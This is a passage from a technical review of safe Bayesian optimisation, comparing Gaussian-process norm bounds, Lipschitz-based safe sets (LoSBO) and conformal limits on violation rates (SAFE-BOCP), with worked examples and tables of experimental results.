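The length scale and height are hyperparameters, meaning they shape the prior rather than describe f directly. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) treats them as random too. The user chooses a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible length scales, and updates it with the data. The user then picks two length scales, ℓ₁ < ℓ₂, such that the true value lies between them with probability at least 1 − δ.

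The method calculates σ with the shortest length scale in the range, ℓ₁, because this usually makes σ larger away from the data. To justify this choice, Capone and colleagues prove that, for a function of one input, σ for any length scale between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ is at most √(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) times σ for ℓ₁. The bound holds because the spectral density of the kernel for ℓ₁, multiplied by ℓ₂/ℓ₁, is at least as large at every frequency as that of any other kernel in the range. With several inputs, the factor is the square root of the product of the ratios for each input.

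The new multiplier for one input is

√(ℓ₂/ℓ₁)·(√β + 2‖y‖/√λ),

where √β is the largest multiplier needed for any fixed length scale in the range. The second term allows for the posterior mean also changing with the length scale. If ρ is the failure probability for a fixed length scale, the bound holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

The theorem's multiplier is far too large for practical use. For 50 measurements with typical size 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1, length scales between 0.1 and 0.4, and √β = 4.8, the formula gives a multiplier of about 290. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplier reaches very high values, and in their experiments they set it to about 1.4 (its square is 2). The experiments therefore test the choice of a shorter length scale but not the theorem's guarantee.

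They compared their band with those of an ordinary GP and a fully Bayesian GP, which averages predictions over many hyperparameter values. The table shows how often test outputs fell outside each band.

| Data set and training points | Short length scale | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
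| Mauna Loa CO₂, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The ordinary GP failed on the robot arm, and more data hardly helped. A band of 1.4 standard deviations should miss about 16% of values if the prior is right. On the house-price data, the new method also missed far more than that. Some of these misses may come from measurement noise, because the band describes f while the test outputs are noisy.

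Capone and colleagues also simulated a one-link arm with a motor, using only ten training points. Over 100 runs, their controller kept the tracking error within the desired limit, while the controllers based on the other two GPs did not.

The method needs a hyperprior on the length scale, but no fixed limits in advance. The experiments mostly used uniform hyperpriors over very wide ranges. When measurements are few, as at the start of safe exploration, short and long length scales can fit the data equally well, so the hyperprior largely determines ℓ₁. Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart to their method for a fixed function with a bounded norm, and regard this as a strong argument for the Bayesian view.

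### A recent attempt at tighter bands

Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, construct bounds without using the posterior standard deviation. Chaining compares the value of a GP at one input with its values at nearby reference inputs, in steps from coarse to fine. To construct a band for a single test input, they first sort the training inputs into groups. The band's centre is the average output of the nearest group, and its half-width is that group's diameter, measured by the kernel distance dₖ, times √(2 ln(2/δ)). This factor is about 3.3 for δ = 0.01.

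They tested the band on one synthetic and five real data sets. Lower scores are better, since the score rises with the band's width and rises steeply if the band covers too few test outputs. At the 99% level, the better of their two versions had the lowest score on all six data sets.

| Data set | Liu and Kok, better version | Lederer and colleagues | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.80 | 3.63 | 5.30 |
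| Sarcos robot arm | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1,761.85 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.84 | 50.03 | 6.85 |

The two very high scores seem to have opposite causes. On the CO₂ data, the score for the bound by Capone and colleagues falls by a factor of 7.4 when the required level drops from 99% to 95%. The penalty for missing coverage would produce the same drop, so the band was probably too narrow. On the fuel data, the score for the 2019 bound hardly changes with the level, which suggests a band about 50 times as wide as the range of the data.

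Good scores on these data sets don't make the new band suitable for safe exploration, because its guarantee applies to one test input at a time, not to the whole domain. Liu and Kok also write that they assume a function with a bounded RKHS norm, but their theorems treat the function as a GP, and a GP draw almost never has a finite norm.

Another problem is that the published algorithm measures a group's diameter using only the training inputs, so the distance from the test input to the group does not affect the band's width. If the nearest group contains a single training point, its diameter is zero, and so is the width of the band. An isolated measurement at the edge of the explored region could therefore produce a zero-width band where a safe algorithm needs a wide one.

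## Is a Lipschitz constant a better assumption than a norm bound?

For safety, a Lipschitz constant L is usually a better assumption than a norm bound B. It restricts the unknown function f less, it doesn't depend on a kernel, and engineers can compare it with what they know about a system. But measurements can't confirm L or B, and an algorithm that relies on L alone also needs a hard limit on the measurement noise.

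Fiedler and colleagues built such an algorithm in 2024 and called it Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO.

### How LoSBO certifies an input

The user supplies L, a safety threshold h, at least one safe input to start from, and a number E that no measurement error exceeds. Suppose that a measurement at x′ gives the value y. LoSBO then adds to its safe set every input x that satisfies

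y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two inputs. The proof of safety takes three lines:

1. f(x′) ≥ y − E, because the measurement error is at most E.
2. f(x) ≥ f(x′) − L·d(x′, x), because f changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. Together, f(x) ≥ y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

The guarantee is deterministic. If L and E are right, every query in every run is safe, with no failure probability δ.

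For example, let h = 0, L = 2 and E = 0.1, and suppose a measurement at 0 gives 0.7. LoSBO then certifies as safe all inputs within (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3 of 0. If a query at 0.3 gives 0.5, the safe set extends another 0.2, to 0.5. If a query at 0.5 then gives 0.2, it extends only another 0.05. The steps get shorter as the function approaches the threshold.

If the true Lipschitz constant were 4, some functions that fit the first measurement would reach zero at a distance of 0.15, so half of the first step could be unsafe. Doubling L always halves the distance that one measurement certifies, so the user can calculate in advance how much a more cautious value would shorten it.

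No rule can certify more inputs from L, E and the measurements alone, because f could equal the highest of the lower limits y − E − L·d(x′, x) over all measurements at every input x′. The function defined by these highest limits has Lipschitz constant L and fits all the data. Control engineers have long used limits of this kind to model systems from data, a method called set membership identification.

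In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest possible error. The doubling prevents false alarms, though it isn't necessary for safety. If E equals the largest possible error, LoSBO may query an input whose true value is just above the threshold, and a negative error can then produce a reading below it. This looks like a violation to an operator and might trigger an emergency stop. With the doubled E, every certified input has a true value far enough above the threshold that no reading there can fall below it.

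### What changes when safety no longer depends on the model

LoSBO keeps the rest of SafeOpt, so it still fits a Gaussian process (GP) and uses the band μ ± β·σ to choose which safe input to query next. SafeOpt also uses this band to determine which inputs are safe. A band that is too narrow can therefore lead to an unsafe query in SafeOpt, but only to an uninformative one in LoSBO.

The multiplier β therefore becomes an ordinary tuning parameter, which the user can change even during a run. The user can also refit the kernel's length scale after every measurement, or choose a kernel whose RKHS doesn't contain f.

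Because LoSBO separates the safe set from the GP band, SafeOpt's proof that it eventually comes close to the best safely reachable value no longer applies. That proof requires the two to be consistent, and in LoSBO they can be inconsistent. LoSBO uses the upper end of the GP band to look for queries that could enlarge the safe set. If the band is too low, it may find none and stop expanding the set, even though another measurement would have certified new inputs as safe.

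Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some situations, but they did not encounter any in their experiments. They argue that a user who is unhappy with the exploration can adjust β.

LoSBO also excludes noise without a hard limit, such as normally distributed noise. A user can replace the hard limit with one that holds with high probability, but then the guarantee is no longer deterministic. For example, if the errors are normal with standard deviation 0.1 and the user sets E = 0.33, the probability that at least one of 20 measurements is too high by more than E is about 1%. Only readings that are too high endanger safety, so errors in the other direction don't count. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* derives high-probability limits for any noise that the user can sample, and such a limit could serve as E.

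SafeOpt also averages out independent errors, so its confidence interval narrows when it measures the same input repeatedly. LoSBO uses each measurement separately. A user could average several measurements and pass the result to LoSBO, but each measurement requires another experiment.

The proof still works if the noise bound varies with the input or over time, or differs between positive and negative errors.

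### The comparison with SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same kind of test as SafeOpt in the first section. They set β = 2, the constant that had caused unsafe queries in SafeOpt.

| | LoSBO | SafeOpt with the true norm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a safety violation | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 0.018% | 30.40% |
| Final performance | 90.90% | 82.45% |

LoSBO did better than SafeOpt, even though SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm and Lipschitz constant. This is mainly because LoSBO subtracts less from a measurement before it extrapolates. The errors in this test were at most 0.01, so LoSBO subtracts E = 0.02. After one measurement, SafeOpt's interval has a half-width of about 1.03, 1.0 of which comes from the norm bound.

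Part of this difference comes from a parameter value that SafeOpt doesn't require. Fiedler and colleagues set the GP's noise variance λ to 0.01, although the actual errors had a variance of about 0.00003. With λ = 0.0001, the half-width would have been about 0.14. That is still seven times LoSBO's margin, but fewer SafeOpt runs might have been stuck at the start.

In the experiments, LoSBO also used an L computed from the true function, with 10% added, which no real user could do. The noise was bounded by construction. Zero violations are therefore expected from the proof and don't show whether a user could find L. The comparison includes SafeOpt with a norm bound four times too small, but not LoSBO with an L that is too small.

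The earlier test in which the Matérn kernel's length scale was four times too long shows the benefit of not depending on a kernel. Fiedler and colleagues report safety violations in 12.57% of SafeOpt's runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. But even 9.43% would be far above the 1% that SafeOpt's guarantee allows.

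The violations don't contradict SafeOpt's theorem, because B = 10 may not have been a valid bound for the kernel with the longer length scale. LoSBO's guarantee was unaffected, because L depends only on the function.

The wrong length scale still affects how well LoSBO explores. When Fiedler and colleagues set it five times too short, the performance of both algorithms fell more than it had with the longer one. With the correct length scale, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference.

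### A version for more inputs

SafeOpt and LoSBO both compare pairs of candidates on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three input dimensions. But LoSBO doesn't need the grid, because its safe set is just the starting inputs and a union of balls. Each measurement certifies a ball around the measured input, with radius (y − E − h)/L.

Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. Within each ball, a standard optimiser searches for the maximum of μ(x) + β·σ(x) from several random starting points. The algorithm then queries the best input found across all the balls. LoS-GP-UCB no longer looks specifically for inputs that could enlarge the safe set, but it keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee.

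On functions of one input, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues also tested it on standard functions of two and six inputs and on a single bump with ten inputs. They ran 100 iterations and compared it only with random search, so these tests show that the method runs in ten dimensions but give little evidence of how it compares with other safe algorithms.

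They again obtained L by evaluating the known test functions on a fine grid. With ten inputs, a grid with only ten points per side would require ten billion evaluations, which would be infeasible for an unknown function even if every evaluation were safe.

### What each assumption implies about the other

A norm bound limits how fast a function can change, through the inequality from the first section:

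|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·dₖ(x, x′),

where the kernel distance dₖ is the norm of the difference between the bumps at x and x′. For the squared exponential kernel, two inputs a distance r apart have

dₖ = √(2 − 2·exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ r/ℓ.

Any valid B therefore gives a valid Lipschitz constant, L = B/ℓ. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, it is √3·B/ℓ.

For the exponential kernel, however, B gives no Lipschitz constant. The kernel distance is about √(2r/ℓ) for small r, which near zero is larger than any fixed multiple of r, so a function in the RKHS can be infinitely steep at a point. But LoSBO's proof also works if L·d is replaced by any bound that rises continuously from zero with distance, such as B·dₖ. So every valid norm bound gives LoSBO a valid assumption about f.

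A Lipschitz constant does not generally bound the RKHS norm. For example, sin(100x)/100 and sin(1000x)/1000 both have slopes of at most 1, and neither exceeds 0.01 in absolute value. On [−1, 1], their norms for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 1 are about 22 and 219. These ripples are too small to matter for most safety thresholds, but adding one to an otherwise smooth function could make a norm bound invalid. A Lipschitz constant does bound the norm in special cases, such as the exponential kernel when the function has one input and a known maximum absolute value.

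Converting B into L can also give a constant that is much too large. The hundred well-separated bumps from the first section have a norm of about 10, so the inequality gives L = 10/ℓ for the squared exponential kernel. Their steepest slope is only about 0.6/ℓ, so the converted constant is about 16 times too large, and each measurement would certify only a sixteenth of the distance that the true constant would allow.

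However, a correct B can constrain the function much more tightly than L between closely spaced samples. In the earlier example with a squared exponential kernel and two samples 0.2 apart, B = 10 limits the error at the midpoint to about 0.07. With only L = 10 and two equal measurements, the function at the midpoint could be 1.0 below them, because a Lipschitz constant allows sharp corners, which the norm bound rules out. A user who trusts both B and L can run both rules and accept any input that either one certifies.

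### Can an engineer know L?

The case for L rests mainly on what people know before they take measurements. Fiedler and colleagues relate L to how sensitive a system is to its settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulations as sources for L, and says practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case.

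In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several safety constraints, each with its own L and E. A setting counts as safe only if the rule certifies it for every constraint. They used the algorithm to tune the steering controller of a real Opel Astra that drove itself around a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights.

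The first constraint required the car to stay within 2 m of its planned path. For the second, the software treated the car as if it were suddenly 1 m off course, and the car had to correct this without turning faster than 0.2 radians per second. The second constraint was meant to detect controllers that would make the car oscillate.

Menn and colleagues scaled each controller parameter to a range from 0 to 1. In simulation, they set the Lipschitz constant L to 10 for the first constraint and 3 for the second, based on a grid of simulated settings and their knowledge of the controller. The first value means that changing one parameter by a tenth of its range changes the car's largest deviation from the path by at most 1 m. An engineer who has driven the car can form an opinion on whether this is true, but would find it much harder to do so for an RKHS norm of 10.

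The assumptions also limit how fast the algorithm can explore. In the simulations, the second constraint had E = 0.1, and its measured safety margin could never exceed 0.2. The algorithm could therefore certify new settings only within (0.2 − 0.1)/3 of a measured setting, or about 3% of a parameter's range.

On the real car, they lowered L for the second constraint from 3 to 1.5, citing expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. They don't explain why half the earlier value was enough. They first tuned one parameter for 15 iterations, which improved the controller's performance score by 70%. They then tuned three parameters from a new starting point for 13 iterations, which improved the score by about 28%. Neither experiment violated a constraint.

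These results are encouraging, but 28 iterations without a violation can't show that L was right. Errors in the communication protocol also gave the algorithm some false measurements, and Menn and colleagues take the outcome as a sign that the method is robust to such errors. The guarantee doesn't cover them, though, because a reading that is too high by more than E can certify an unsafe setting.

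The simulations don't show an advantage in safety either. Across 100 runs per setting, neither the new algorithm nor the version of SafeOpt for several constraints caused a violation. The two also performed similarly when each waited for a result before choosing what to test next.

The practical benefit was that Menn and colleagues could change the statistical model freely. They fitted the kernel's parameters during the run, a practice that had led to violations in earlier work with SafeOpt. They also let the car keep driving while the algorithm chose the next setting. The GP treated the setting under test as if its result were already known, while the safe set used only completed measurements. In simulations with two or three parameters, this version found better controllers than SafeOpt.

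### The case against L

Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO needs two numbers that are also unknown, L and the noise limit E, and that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating an RKHS norm. Their objection is supported by the fact that the steepest slope between any two exact samples gives only a lower bound on L. With noisy samples, the user must first subtract 2E from the difference between the two readings, which weakens the bound further.

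The unseen dip is also a problem when estimating L from data, because equal samples on either side of it give a measured slope of zero. Fiedler and colleagues themselves reject such estimates in this setting, because the necessary measurements would already have to be safe. The two groups therefore agree that data can't establish L, but disagree about how much other knowledge helps.

That knowledge is least reliable near instability. In the earlier example from Tokmak and colleagues, the final deviation rises from almost zero to about 22,000 as a constant increases from 0.9999 to 1.0001, an average slope of about 100 million. With an L that large, even a safety margin of 0.5 would certify only a distance of 0.000000005. An engineer who had seen only stable behavior would be unlikely to guess so large an L.

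However, LoSBO doesn't need a bound on how steep the function is far below the threshold. If the domain is convex, we can replace every value of f below some level just under h with that level. The altered function has the same safe inputs as f, and the proof also works with the altered function's Lipschitz constant. In the example, if a final deviation of up to 1 counts as safe, L falls from more than 100 million to about 100,000, which is still a very large slope.

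Cutting off the function in the same way usually fails for a norm bound, because it creates a kink that makes the norm infinite for the smoother kernels.

No finite L is valid if performance jumps at the edge of the safe region, for example because a robot either completes a step or falls. No finite norm bound is valid with a continuous kernel either, since every function in its RKHS is continuous. The user could instead measure something that changes gradually, such as how far the robot leans, and set the threshold on that.

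### Other geometric assumptions

A Lipschitz constant is one of several geometric facts a user might know about a function. In 2022, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe proposed geometrically constrained kernel regression, which builds such facts into the estimate. They say the method produces a prediction and smoothed upper and lower bounds that all obey the stated constraints, and that a Lipschitz constant is a special case. Bounds calculated directly from L are made of cones with sharp tips, so smoother bounds may be easier to use in a controller.

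LoSBO doesn't need these smooth bounds, because it only has to decide whether an input is safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that constraints more general than a Lipschitz constant could be useful in safe optimisation, but leave this to future work. In his 2025 thesis, Fiedler also recommends combining kernels with geometric knowledge as an alternative to the norm bound.

Tokmak and colleagues instead suggest adapting their random-function method to estimate Lipschitz constants with a guarantee. The user would no longer have to choose L, but the guarantee would again depend on whether the random functions resemble the unknown function.

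## Can a learner start with a wrong bound and correct it safely?

An algorithm that starts with too small a norm bound B can correct it and still find the maximum of the unknown function f, but it can't guarantee that every query before the correction is safe. Methods that don't need a valid B at the start therefore have weaker guarantees. Some guarantee that average performance approaches the best possible, and others limit the share of unsafe queries.

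### Enlarging the function class

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, extended GP-UCB, a standard optimisation algorithm without safety constraints. GP-UCB always queries the input with the highest upper limit μ(x) + β·σ(x). Their version, A-GP-UCB, starts with guesses ℓ₀ for the length scale and B₀ for the norm bound. At step t, it uses

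ℓₜ = ℓ₀/g(t),  Bₜ = b(t)·g(t)^d·B₀.

Here d is the number of inputs, and g and b are functions that start at 1 and grow without limit. Raising b allows larger norms under the same kernel, while raising g shortens the length scale, which allows rougher functions.

The factor g(t)^d is needed because the norm of f changes with the kernel. Dividing the length scale by g multiplies the norm by at most g^(d/2) (Bull, 2011), so g^d is more than enough. Once the class of allowed functions contains f, every later class does too.

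The guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall from the maximum over all queries. Let ℓ and B be the true length scale and a valid norm bound for it, and let t₀ be the first step at which g(t₀) ≥ ℓ₀/ℓ and b(t₀) ≥ B/B₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps satisfies

R_T ≤ 2B·t₀ + β_T·√(C·T·I_T),

where C depends only on the noise level and I_T = ½ ln det(I + K/λ) measures how much the measurements reveal about f.

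Before t₀, the error band may miss f. But with k(x, x) = 1, f stays between −B and B, so each of these steps adds at most 2B to the regret. From t₀ on, the band is valid and the usual GP-UCB analysis applies. If g and b grow slowly enough, for example logarithmically with a squared exponential kernel, the second term grows more slowly than T and the average regret falls to zero.

Early mistakes add little to average regret over a long run. With B = 4 and t₀ = 1,000, the early steps add at most 8,000 to total regret, or 0.008 per step when averaged over a million steps.

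But the wait can be very long. If b(t) = ln t and the true norm is 16 times the initial guess, t₀ is about 8.9 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee means little until t is large enough. Their practical version enlarges the function class whenever the estimated regret falls below a reference curve such as t^0.9.

In tests on functions of norm 4 with an initial norm bound of B₀ = 0.25, GP-UCB never converged, even with the correct length scale. A-GP-UCB started with the same bound and a length scale ten times too long, but came close to the maximum. It explored more than GP-UCB with the correct norm bound and length scale, so its total regret was higher.

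### Later work on regret

A-GP-UCB never stops enlarging the class, so it keeps exploring more than necessary. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) presents an algorithm that instead keeps the longer length scales in use while gradually adding shorter ones. With one input, only five length scales cover a hundredfold range. The algorithm picks the one with the lowest regret bound so far and drops any that perform much worse than their bounds imply. Its regret bound exceeds the ideal by a factor of only about ln g(T), compared with a factor of g(T) for A-GP-UCB. An extension also handles an unknown norm.

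Several papers from 2026 also concern regret, and they still use a norm bound:

- Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, minimise the average loss under the worst conditions, such as a market crash. The user supplies a finite list of models, at least one of which must be correct. The algorithm discards a model when its accumulated prediction errors exceed what noise and its own error band can explain. That band contains B.
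- Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges (2026), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels*, let the algorithm switch between different ways of stretching the input axes. They prove that one constant bounds the norm of f under all of them, but the theorem only states that this constant exists, and the algorithm needs its value to compute β.
- *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) covers functions that lie outside the norm bound but within a distance ε of a function inside it. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, introduced this setting. The new regret bound still contains a term of εT, or ε per step.

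Margraf and colleagues motivate their work with the risk of catastrophic decisions, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm avoids them while it learns. The algorithm discards a wrong model only after that model has made bad predictions at inputs already queried.

### Why safety does not tolerate early mistakes

Raising the norm bound B enlarges the function class and widens the confidence band. In GP-UCB, the wider band makes unexplored inputs look more promising, so the algorithm tries them and finds what it had missed, whereas in SafeOpt it makes fewer inputs count as safe. A safe-optimization algorithm that starts with a small B and raises it therefore applies its weakest safety test at the beginning, when it has the fewest measurements.

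A learner that starts with too small a bound can make an unsafe query before correcting it. In the earlier example with a single exact measurement, f(0) = 1, the kernel is squared exponential and the safety threshold is 0. Suppose the true norm is 2 and the algorithm starts with B = 1.2, then raises B by 10% after every query. At a distance of one length scale, the error bound with B = 1.2 gives a lower limit of 0.08, so the algorithm may query there. But a function of norm 2 that fits the measurement can have the value −0.77 at that input. In that case the first query is unsafe, and B doesn't reach 2 until the seventh.

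The unsafe reading shows that B = 1.2 is too small and raises the lower bound on the norm to 2, which happens to be the true norm. But no finite set of measurements can show that 2 is large enough. The regret theorem doesn't help, because t₀ depends on the true length scale and norm. A user could stay within the initial safe inputs until B is certainly large enough, but would need to know a valid B to decide how long to wait.

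SafeOpt intersects each confidence interval with all earlier ones, so a version that increases the norm bound B would also have to discard the old intervals. The method of Tokmak and colleagues, which recalculates B from random functions, likewise needs a large enough B from the first query on.

A wrong length scale can also lead to unsafe queries. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that, in tests on antenna settings, changing the length scale widened the region the algorithm classified as safe and raised the risk of unsafe queries. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that many researchers keep the kernel parameters fixed for this reason, but that it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

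### Correcting the band after each outcome

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, allow some unsafe queries. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, sets SafeOpt's multiplier β without a norm bound. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of error bands according to how often earlier decisions were wrong.

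The user chooses the number of queries T, the largest acceptable share α of unsafe ones, and a step size η. An input x is safe if a constraint function q satisfies q(x) ≥ 0, and the user must know at least one safe input. In the noise-free version, the algorithm keeps a score v, which starts at some v₁ below 1, and repeats these steps:

1. It queries an input and measures q there. It sets u = 1 if the input was unsafe and u = 0 otherwise.
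2. It changes the score from v to v + η·(u − a), where a is a target slightly below α.
3. It limits the new score to the range from 0 to 1 and sets β so that a normally distributed quantity lies within β standard deviations of its mean with that probability. A score of 0 gives β = 0, 0.5 gives 0.67, 0.95 gives 1.96, and 1 or more gives an infinite β.
4. It treats an input as safe if μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≥ 0 or if it is one of the inputs known to be safe from the start. SafeOpt's usual rule then selects the next query from these inputs.

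When β is infinite, only the inputs known from the start remain, so the next query is certainly safe. The target is

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − v₁)/η) / (T − 1).

For example, with T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 2 and v₁ = 0, the target a is about 0.086. An unsafe query raises the score by 1.83, and a safe one lowers it by 0.17. If the first query is unsafe, the algorithm must choose its next five queries from the inputs known to be safe.

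### What the guarantee covers

At most αT of the T queries are unsafe, for every constraint function q and in every run. Only an unsafe query can raise the score, and unsafe queries happen only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). Adding up all the changes in the score shows that the number of unsafe queries equals aT plus the total change divided by η. The formula for a keeps this number at or below αT.

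Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any positive α, but the proof requires a to be at least zero, because safe queries would otherwise raise the score too. With η = 2 and v₁ = 0, αT must therefore be at least 1.5, so the lowest valid limit for 50 queries is 3%. No settings allow a limit below 1/T, because β is finite at the first query and a single unsafe query already exceeds such a limit.

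This guarantee does not depend on the Gaussian process. An algorithm that counted its unsafe queries and, after αT of them, queried only the known safe inputs would satisfy the same limit. The model and the changing β affect when the algorithm uses its allowance of unsafe queries and how well it uses them. Unused allowance also accumulates, so in the example with T = 100, 50 safe queries could lower the score enough to allow six unsafe queries in a row before β became infinite.

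This limit is much weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee, even when the percentages are the same. Suppose engineers tune 100 machines with 100 queries each. With a correct B and δ = 0.05, SafeOpt is expected to make an unsafe query on at most five machines. With α = 0.05, SAFE-BOCP may make up to five unsafe queries on every machine. A slight violation also counts the same toward the limit as a disastrous one.

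If measurements of q are noisy, an unsafe input can produce a safe reading. A second version therefore counts a query as unsafe whenever the reading is below a positive margin. For 25 queries with normal noise and an accepted failure probability of 10%, this margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations. The method then guarantees that the share of unsafe queries is at most α with probability at least 90%. It requires independent measurement errors and either a known bound on the noise distribution or samples of the noise.

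The published proof for this version has a gap. It assumes that the algorithm never counts a query as unsafe when β is infinite, but even a known safe input can give a reading below the margin. The result still holds because such false alarms only make the algorithm more cautious, and truly unsafe queries can happen only while the score is below 1.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues first used a constraint function built to have a norm of 1.69. In some tests, they gave both algorithms a length scale three times too long. They measured performance as the objective value at the input the algorithm recommends, as a share of the best safe value.

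| Test | SAFE-BOCP | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length scale, limit 30%, 50 queries | 97.5% by query 20, within the limit throughout | 94.5% by query 25, above the limit for much of the run |
| Correct length scale and B, limit 10%, 20 queries | 84.5%, within the limit | About 83%, no unsafe queries |
| Wrong length scale, limit 10%, 20 queries | About 87.5%, within the limit | Higher performance, above the limit |

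The second row shows that SAFE-BOCP gains little when SafeOpt's assumptions are true. SafeOpt performed almost as well without a single unsafe query.

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt with noisy measurements and the wrong length scale. They set B to ten times the norm under the correct kernel, but SafeOpt still met its safety requirement only when the noise was large. Larger noise widens SafeOpt's confidence band. SAFE-BOCP met its own, weaker requirement at every noise level.

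They also tested the algorithms on film recommendations, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe, and on a simulated chemical reactor with adjustable temperature and acidity. Nobody knew the true norms, so they set B = 3 for SafeOpt. SafeOpt recommended films that users rated below 4, and in the reactor it again met its requirement only when the noise was large. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limits in both cases. The theorem already guarantees this, so the experiments are mainly evidence about performance.

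### Where a limited violation rate is acceptable

Allowing a limited rate of violations makes sense when each one does little harm, can be reversed and is detected before the next query. Examples include recommending a film that the user dislikes, running a small laboratory reaction whose product can be thrown away, and making an unsafe query in a simulator, which wastes only computing time.

The limit is unsuitable if one violation can destroy the system or injure someone. After a quadrotor crashes, the algorithm can't return to a known safe setting and continue with a larger β.

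Medical trials are a harder case because doctors accept some risk when they test a new treatment. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to trials in which a treatment counts as unsafe if the patient would have done noticeably better with standard care. Nobody can observe that alternative outcome, so the method estimates an upper bound on it from earlier patients. This estimate is too low with probability ε, so the algorithm must aim for a stricter limit, (α − ε)/(1 − ε) instead of α. The guarantee also assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones, after reweighting if necessary.

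Avery and colleagues give the example of a blood-pressure trial in which at most 1% of treatments may be worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance. With ε = 0.005, η = 2 and v₁ = 0, the condition on αT means the trial needs about 300 patients before the proof applies. A 1% limit would permit ten violations among 1,000 patients, however serious each one was. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.
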